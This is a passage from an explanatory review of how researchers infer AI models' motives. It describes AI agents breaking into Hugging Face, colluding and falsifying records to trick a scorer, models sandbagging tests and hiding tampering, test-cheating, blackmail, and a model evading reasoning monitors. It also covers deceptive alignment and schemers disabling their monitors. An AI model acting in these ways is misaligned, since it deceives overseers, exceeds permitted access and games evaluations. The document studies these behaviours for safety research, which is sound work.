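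Summerfield and colleagues' most important complaint is that researchers often have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. If it sometimes recommends the first and sometimes the second, nobody is alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues think many shutdown experiments have the same structure, with two conflicting instructions and a more menacing story. They also criticise the blackmail scenario because its designers say it closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario showed that a model can produce blackmail but gave little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

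The dessert comparison fits Gemini and GPT-5 better than Grok 4, which usually went on resisting after the researchers had resolved the conflict.

Researchers who worry about worst cases can reasonably defend the use of anecdotes, because a single clear case is enough to show that something dangerous can happen. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern can show which. That is right about motive, but a developer may need to prevent a harmful act before anyone knows its motive. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the ape comparison fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving so quickly that a study with every possible control might come too late to be useful.

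Models also differ from Nim in a way that helps researchers. An experimenter can run a model a thousand times with one sentence changed, as the DeepMind team did, whereas Terrace could not return Nim to exactly the same state and change one of his trainer's gestures.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Nobody had given them a story about an affair or an approaching shutdown. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

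*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, but an observer who knew only what the agents did might suppose that they wanted to steal the answers to the test.

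Part of the investigators' evidence is that the agents had little use for stolen answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had not found the flag in the intended way. Because of faults in the test, many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the investigators write that learning to trick the scorer seems to have mattered more to the agents than finding legitimate solutions.

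The agents' reasoning traces support this interpretation. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared resources.

Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it expected to fail anyway, and some of these agents did expect to fail.

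The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, which is much better evidence than a few striking quotations. However, the transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the analysis, and the investigators describe these agents as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small share of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results, although the investigators saw only small tests of this kind. A reasoning trace also may not give the real cause of an action.

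The agents were fairly clearly trying to learn about the scorer, since their messages, reasoning and choice of projects all support this. Why they wanted to trick it is less certain. Understanding the scorer was an instrumental goal, which may have come from a wish for a passing grade, a drive to complete any task at all costs, or a habit that training had rewarded. A reader of an investigator's personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence favoured the simple explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

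Investigators could test this by running the agents again in a sealed copy of the environment and telling them truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents wanted a passing grade, they should submit the flags they had already worked out and stop investigating the scorer. If they kept investigating it, they must have had some other motive.

The agents also put much effort into altering records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to deceive the people in charge. Greenblatt reports that the investigators looked for signs of this motive but rarely found them; the agents mostly wanted to deceive the scorer.

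### Beliefs and goals together

The scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Much of what they did makes sense only if one knows that they believed otherwise. An observer who assumed that they understood the test correctly would have needed a different goal to explain the attack. Davidson and Lewis's interpreters faced the same problem with a woman who puts salt in her tea.

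*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows how much trouble this ambiguity causes in research on deception. It defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To tell whether a model's false statement meets this definition, a researcher has to establish what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and each answer depends on the other. A model that contradicts what it said in an earlier conversation may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed its belief, in which case it is honestly reporting the new one.

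An agent can create a false impression without having any belief about the person it misleads. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be deceiving its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. A dog that understands what its owner thinks should give up or try something else, while one with a learned habit will probably go on whining.

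Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a language model that researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

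Researchers often put a model into a fictional situation that encourages lying, because its usual persona rarely lies. Smith and colleagues argue that when the model then lies, it is unclear whether it is trying to mislead anyone or following an instruction to play a dishonest character.

### Convicting or clearing a model

Companies increasingly need answers about particular incidents. According to The Decoder, a METR report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. Calling an act deliberate is a claim about motive, which an investigator has to justify.

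Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, call investigating a model's motives "model incrimination", although it can also clear a model. They read the reasoning traces for possible motives and then change the prompt or the environment to test each one. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper that sets out the same procedure, explains that one experiment is not enough because nobody can look up a model's true motive. Investigators therefore have to rely on agreement between independent tests.

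DeepSeek's R1 model took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. R1 deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5% of runs, apparently to protect itself. But its reasoning traces showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. Singh and colleagues made the user's intention clearer, partly by moving the warning to a section that the user had not meant the model to see. They also made clear that the consequences still applied, so a model that wanted to protect itself would still have had a reason to fail. With all the changes, the rate fell to 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero, but the researchers were less sure about its motive because they could not read its full reasoning.

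A sceptic could object that some combination of changes will make almost any misbehaviour disappear. A change that does so clears the model of a suspected bad motive only if that motive would still give the model as much reason to misbehave as before. Moving the warning meets this condition only if the model still believed the warning.

Another case tested something close to loyalty between models. Several models took a maths test and found a note in which a "previous instance" of themselves said it had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked each model whether it had noticed anything suspicious. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a human whistleblower, the rate fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models.

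In its reasoning, R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, which suggests that it did not simply trust a note from itself more. It often argued that it was the same model and should therefore act consistently. When the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the previous instance from its reasoning and let it continue, concealment fell to 33%. R1 also concealed the tampering less often when the note no longer ended with an appeal for understanding, so the tendency depended partly on encouragement.

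Some acts have several motives. Singh and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and let it discover that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35%, about three times the drop from any other single change. The rate came close to zero only when they removed several possible reasons together.

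Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several stronger reasons, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. Testing one motive at a time can therefore miss a weaker one.

Disclosure also depended on the recipient. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. If its only motive had been an objection to the surveillance, it should have told the reporter at least as often as the board. Its goal seems to have been to protect people about to make a financial decision. In notes explaining its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethical concerns less often, although removing the ethical material had the largest effect.

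Anthropic has automated part of this work with a system that proposes explanations for a model's behaviour and tests them by editing prompts. A language model writes the explanations and they may be partly wrong, so the researchers do not treat them as established. They evaluate only predictions about whether a particular edit will change the behaviour, because they can measure the result.

In the hardest of these cases, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking to find a secret number using a program that reported whether each guess was too high or too low. The program was wrong 30% of the time, and its code revealed where the number was stored. The model read the stored number in 76.8% of runs. When the program was always correct, the model still did this in 8.1% of runs. *Model Incrimination* attributes the model's shortcuts to a general preference for options that take less effort.

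That does not settle whether Kimi knew it was doing something the user would not want. When the researchers asked it after a run whether reading the number had been legitimate, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never answered yes when they described the same behaviour as someone else's. Kimi may have recognised the cheating all along, or it may have judged its behaviour differently while it was working. *Model Incrimination* reports no evidence that the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes, but flaws in the tests prevented the researchers from ruling this out.

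## Can motives be found by looking inside a system or asking it?

Researchers can rule out many motives by changing a prompt and running a model again, but such reruns did not settle whether Kimi knew it was cheating. They can also examine the network's activity while it works, or read what the model writes about its reasons. Looking inside has revealed causes of behaviour that nobody could have seen from outside, but few of them are clearly goals.

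### Reading activity and changing it

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To build one for the tax agent, researchers could record its activations at many points and label each recording by whether a test was failing at the time. They would then adjust the weights until the total was high when a test was failing and low otherwise. If the probe also works on new recordings, the activations contain information about whether a test is failing.

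Even if a classifier can extract information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. Activations correlate with many facts about the network's input, and a good enough classifier can find most of them. For instance, the algorithm that steered the robot with living neurons did not use the firing rate, even though it was very informative to a classifier.

Researchers can find out whether a network uses a representation only by changing that representation. In steering, they replace the activations h with h + αv, where v is a list of numbers that stands for a concept and α sets the strength of the change. In patching, they replace some of the activations with ones recorded from a different input. If the behaviour changes in the way the concept predicts, the representation is probably one of its causes. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may not use the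 representation, or may hold the same information elsewhere. Interventions can mislead because they can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, so researchers compare them with changes that should have no effect.

### A network that looked for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal by looking inside a network. The network had 3.5 million parameters, and another team had trained it to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

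In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice correctly in 82% of cases. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected its choice even when the number of steps was the same, so the network seems to have responded to straight-line distance as well as path length.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influenced the choice mainly by encoding the position of the cheese.

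The researchers then increased one of the layer's 32,768 activations, and the network often moved to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but a high value may instead mean "the cheese is here". If so, the edit gave the network a false belief about where the cheese was and didn't change its goal. In line with this interpretation, subtracting the change in activations caused by adding cheese to a maze often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding that change to the activations did not make the network seek cheese more, though we might expect it to if it had strengthened a desire. The experiments found a representation that the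 pursuit of cheese depends on, but the later layers must be partly responsible for turning that representation into pursuit.

### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), applies probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The researchers gave it the whole grid as text and asked for one move at a time. They had also tried hiding parts of the grid, but then both this model and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked back and forth or into known dead ends. In those conditions, the researchers could not have told a weak goal from a lack of ability.

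The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. Every move was optimal in open rooms, but only 67% of moves were optimal in the mazes. The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it (turning rows into columns), or swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none made a significant difference to the model's performance. A model that had merely learned to favour moving up or right would have done worse on some of the altered grids.

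The model succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another layout, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

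Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. The instructions may have contributed, since they explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door. Either way, an observer who saw only the detours might conclude that the model had a second goal, collecting keys.

The researchers next looked for an internal representation of the grid in the model. They trained probes to identify what was in a given square, such as a wall, the goal or the agent, from the square's coordinates and some of the model's activations. A linear probe was at most about 39% accurate, but a small neural network reached about 70%. The neural network usually labelled several squares around the goal as the goal. Its best prediction of the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even on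 the largest grids.

The researchers used these decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the grid. A model that moves left when the goal is above it may be pursuing something else, or it may have misjudged where the goal is. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This supports the second explanation for many of the mistakes, which the behavioural results alone could not do.

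This support is limited, however. The model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map, with about 87% optimal on the grid and 83% on the map. Most moves that were wrong on the map were right on the grid, so the map is at best an imprecise copy of what the model was using. The researchers improved the match by allowing up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but more moves will match under a looser standard regardless of what the model represents. Some moves will also match by chance, because the model has only four options.

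A second probe tested for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not infer later moves from earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model wrote its reasoning trace and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, but even with them the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

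Reasoning also made the maps less accurate. According to the poster for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, and the share of goal squares it recognised fell from 83% to 56%. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action. The information could also still be there in a form the probe reads less well.

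To test whether the model uses the information the probes decode, the researchers replaced its activations with ones recorded on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activations of one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers always changed it, but that is close to giving the model a different grid, so the causal link between the decoded maps and the moves remains unproven. The probes also had no label for keys, so they cannot explain the detours. They located the goal's square on the grid, but did not find a state that motivates the model to reach it.

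### Desperation and failing tests

Researchers at Anthropic have had more success with interventions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt it, and averaged the network's activations over those stories. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left a pattern, or vector, for each one.

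Such a vector might only detect emotional words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, criticises earlier studies of emotion in language models because their test sentences named the emotions. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues also used messages that did not name emotions. In one, a user reports taking a dose of a painkiller. The researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the activity of the emotion vectors changed with it.

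The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The model compared 64 activities in pairs, and the researchers gave each activity an Elo score, like a chess player's rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two chess players were evenly matched, a 212-point gain would raise one player's expected score from 50% to about 77%.

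Another experiment resembles the case of the tax agent. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. In one task, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. As the model's attempts failed, the "desperate" vector became more active. The model then noticed that the numbers in the tests were evenly spaced and wrote a shortcut that would give wrong answers for many other lists. When the tests passed, the vector's activity fell.

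That pattern is only a correlation, but the researchers also steered the model on seven tasks of this kind. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, about a tenth of the usual size of the activations, and in about 70% when they added it at the same strength. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In the blackmail scenario, adding the "desperate" vector at a lower strength led to threats in 72% of runs, and subtracting it led to none.

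This is good evidence that the representation influences the behaviour, but it does not identify a motive, because desperation is not itself a goal. A desperate agent may cheat to pass the tests, to please the company or to avoid deletion, and the vector does not distinguish between these goals. It seems to affect how far the model will go for whatever goal it has.

It is also unclear whose desperation the vectors represent. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering cannot show whether a system has emotions of its own. A network trained on human writing needs concepts such as fear to predict text, so changing those concepts will change the text even if the system feels no fear. On this view,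 better evidence would be a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that human ideas about emotion cannot fully explain. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas these representations only adjust the model's output.

Sofroniew and colleagues, who do not claim that the model feels anything, reply that a language model works by playing the character of an assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the system does. That is enough reason for a developer to monitor the vector. Chalmers's distinction between representing a thing and having it as a goal implies that identifying the model's motive requires more evidence. Researchers would have to show that the state leads to different actions when the model's beliefs change, and that these actions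 still serve the same end. Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint about behavioural measures applies here too, because researchers can test only the goals they have thought of.

### What reasoning traces leave out

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. They can test this by altering the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Suppose a trace contains the line "17 × 6 = 102" and a researcher changes the result to 112. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that line, although it may instead have noticed the mistake.

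Another test uses hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the answer the model first gave. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. Many researchers then check whether the trace mentions the professor, and call the trace unfaithful if it does not.

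The paper argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might make the model reconsider answer B and find an argument for it. If that argument led to the final answer, a trace that gives the argument but omits the hint is incomplete but not false. A model can also mention a hint that did not influence it. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

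A reasoning trace may be accurate but omit the main factor, and for someone looking for motives, that omission can matter as much as a falsehood. *Lie to Me* reports that researchers now distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what matters from the trace. One study found that three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only one type of hint. Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that passes a faithfulness test on exam questions may still fail when it has something to hide.

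When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector in the list-adding task, the model cheated every time, compared with 30% of the time without steering. Yet its writing showed no sign of desperation. Its calm explanation was that the lists were evenly spaced and a formula would be faster. This was true and described how the model cheated, but it left out what had made cheating so much more likely. Subtracting the "calm" vector also made the model cheat every time, but in that case its output included capitals and a question about whether it was "supposed to CHEAT".

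Reasoning traces can still contain causes of a model's behaviour. When researchers deleted certain sentences from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, it concealed tampering less often. Because they measured the effect of a change, their conclusion did not depend on assuming that the trace was accurate.

### Asking the model

The answers a model gives afterwards are weaker evidence of its motives. Kimi usually excused its own shortcut, but not the same act by someone else. A language model can also answer a question about itself the way it writes any other text, by producing something plausible, and an answer that would be plausible from a person may be false for the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

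Training also changes the answers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from before and after post-training, how they felt about the possibility of Anthropic no longer offering the model. The earlier version wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The later one wrote that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The "brooding" vector was also much more active in the later version, so the answer was consistent with a measurement inside the network. But post-training could have produced both the activity and the answer, and neither shows that the model would act to avoid replacement.

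A better test of self-knowledge would use a cause that the researchers control. They could steer a model towards desperation in half of its runs, without telling it which, and then ask it what had influenced its work. If the model identified the steered runs more often than an outside reader of the same transcripts, it would have some access to its own state. If the outside reader did just as well, the model might only be interpreting its own writing.

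### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Developers rely on reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, but this may become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

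These tests mostly measured how well Astra can hide when asked, not whether it has a motive to hide. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors that raise the flags depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less that would reveal misbehaviour.

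OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were more worried about future models. Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the network can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so do more of its work without producing text. They feared that other companies would take this design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

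OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its reasoning trace. To test an audit, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and trained them not to confess. The models' denials are worthless as evidence because training produced them. The researchers then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and recorded how often it found the hidden behaviour.

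Several tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator much. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation, which means they worked by observing its behaviour in more situations. Models that had learned the behaviour from specially written documents were also easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples. An investigator's success at finding planted behaviours therefore may not predict how well it would find a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training.

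## Where do the goals of a trained system come from?

Researchers planted the hidden behaviours in the *AuditBench* models. A system can also learn a goal that nobody planted, even when its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. The standard example comes from a simple video game.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates unlimited new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

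In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on this game until it reliably finished levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

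The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. If the designers had rewarded it for reaching the end instead, every run would have received the same reward, so training would have made the same adjustments and produced the same network. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, faces a similar ambiguity. Here the designers knew the reward, but it still did not determine which goal the agent would learn.

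Something else must have favoured "go right". Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. "Go right" seems simpler, since an agent can do it without recognising a coin.

The agent still collected many of the moved coins, because they were often on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may not mean that the trained agent even partly wanted the coin, since it could be due only to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek the coin out, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

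The agent's new goal might also have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. Their system also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps the training process judge the agent's actions. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same rewards had thus led the agent to go right and the critic to value being near the wall, both in place of getting the coin.

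More varied training reduced the problem. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if the coin's position in training varied within the last 20% of the level. But designers can only vary the coin's position on purpose if they have thought of "go right" as a possible goal. Training may also need a lot of variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, to find cheese near one corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

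An agent can also keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it stops being useful. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. GPT-OSS-20B made similar detours for a useless key, but nobody has traced them to its training.

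Langosco and colleagues used a calculation from *Agents and Devices* to distinguish agents with the wrong goal from agents that have stopped working. The calculation gives the probability that a system is an agent, meaning that it is pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, this probability was above 99.9% for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck when it started from an unfamiliar square.

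### A search inside the network

A high score on that calculation does not show what kind of process produced the behaviour. The CoinRun agent may work out how to get to the right, or it may only have a habit of moving that way. This distinction is central to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

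Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well on the designers' objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. It may find a network that is itself an optimiser, for instance one that predicts the results of several plans and chooses the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses to choose between plans its mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and training keeps whichever mesa-objective produced good results by that measure.

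"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent's own objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. It offers the comparison only as an illustration and says that it won't hold up under close scrutiny.

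"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the "behavioral objective", which is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to do whatever a bottle cap does, but this is one of the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Only a system that searches has a mesa-objective, and finding it requires knowing how the system works inside.

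As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, the CoinRun result is not evidence for learned optimisers, because an agent can misgeneralise without any internal search. A learned optimiser would be more worrying than a system that had only learned a habit, because it could search for new ways to reach its objective when the familiar way no longer worked. Hubinger and colleagues also describe "deceptive alignment", in which a learned optimiser understands the base objective but pursues it during training only as a means to its own objective. During training, it would then appear to behave as well as a system that shared its designers' aims.

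### What reward does to a network

Many researchers have assumed that a sufficiently capable system trained on reward will come to want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this misunderstands what reward does. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. In the simplest of them, the change in the network's weights after an action is

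Δθ = α × R × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for a small step size and R for the reward that followed. The last term is the direction of change that raises the probability of action a in situation s. The reward only sets the size of the change, and the network need not receive it as an input.

In Turner's example, whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, a person presses a button that delivers reward. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, but nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that. If the room happened to be blue, we would not expect the robot to have learned to pursue blue walls, and Turner thinks people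 need an argument for expecting it to pursue reward, just as they would for blue walls.

Turner argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that real training does not meet. One such condition is that the agent tries every possible action at least once, and an agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

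Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The tax agent's deletion is weak evidence that it is a reward optimiser, because it might have found this unintended way to pass the tests without caring about its score. A better test would let the agent choose between repairing the program for no score and raising its score while leaving the program broken.

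Part of the argument is weaker for language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, whereas the robot had not learned about it when its training began. A language model may already reason in writing about how to score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning like any other. Turner has since accepted this point, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce systems that mainly seek reward. In an Anthropic experiment that led Claude by small steps towards tampering with its own reward function, Claude tampered with it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong desire to control the reward, although a model could also seek reward by doing its tasks in whatever way scores best.

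### Which motives does training favour?

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats a desire for reward as one of several motives that training might favour. It describes "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside a network that drives its actions, from a simple habit to an elaborate plan. A causal graph traces the consequences of those actions. One possible consequence is that the pattern itself survives training and influences what the system does once it is deployed.

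For the tax agent, a path through such a graph might start with a pattern that leads the agent to delete a failing test. The remaining tests pass, the reward is high, and training strengthens the pattern. The pattern then still affects the agent's actions when the company uses it, and that influence could eventually bring the agent power. The model asks which patterns do most, through their actions in training, to cause their own influence in deployment, and expects those patterns to be more likely to end up in the finished system. It finds three main kinds:

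- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the path, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and want influence in deployment because it will give them the power to reach that goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that worked in training, such as writing the expected answers into a program or flattering the user.

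All three would delete the test in training if that earned the most reward, so we can't distinguish them using training records. Their behaviour differs only when the situation changes. A deployed schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would be much less likely to carry out a plan with no precedent in its training.

The model explains why good behaviour in training is compatible with very different motives, but it gives no estimate of how common each kind is. In a later clarification, one of its authors acknowledged that it also leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might turn out to matter most. An agent that thinks about its conflicting aims might settle on a goal that training never directly strengthened. The same author expects culture to shape the motives of AI systems, as it has shaped those of people, once the systems can remember more and communicate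 better with one another.

### Choosing a character

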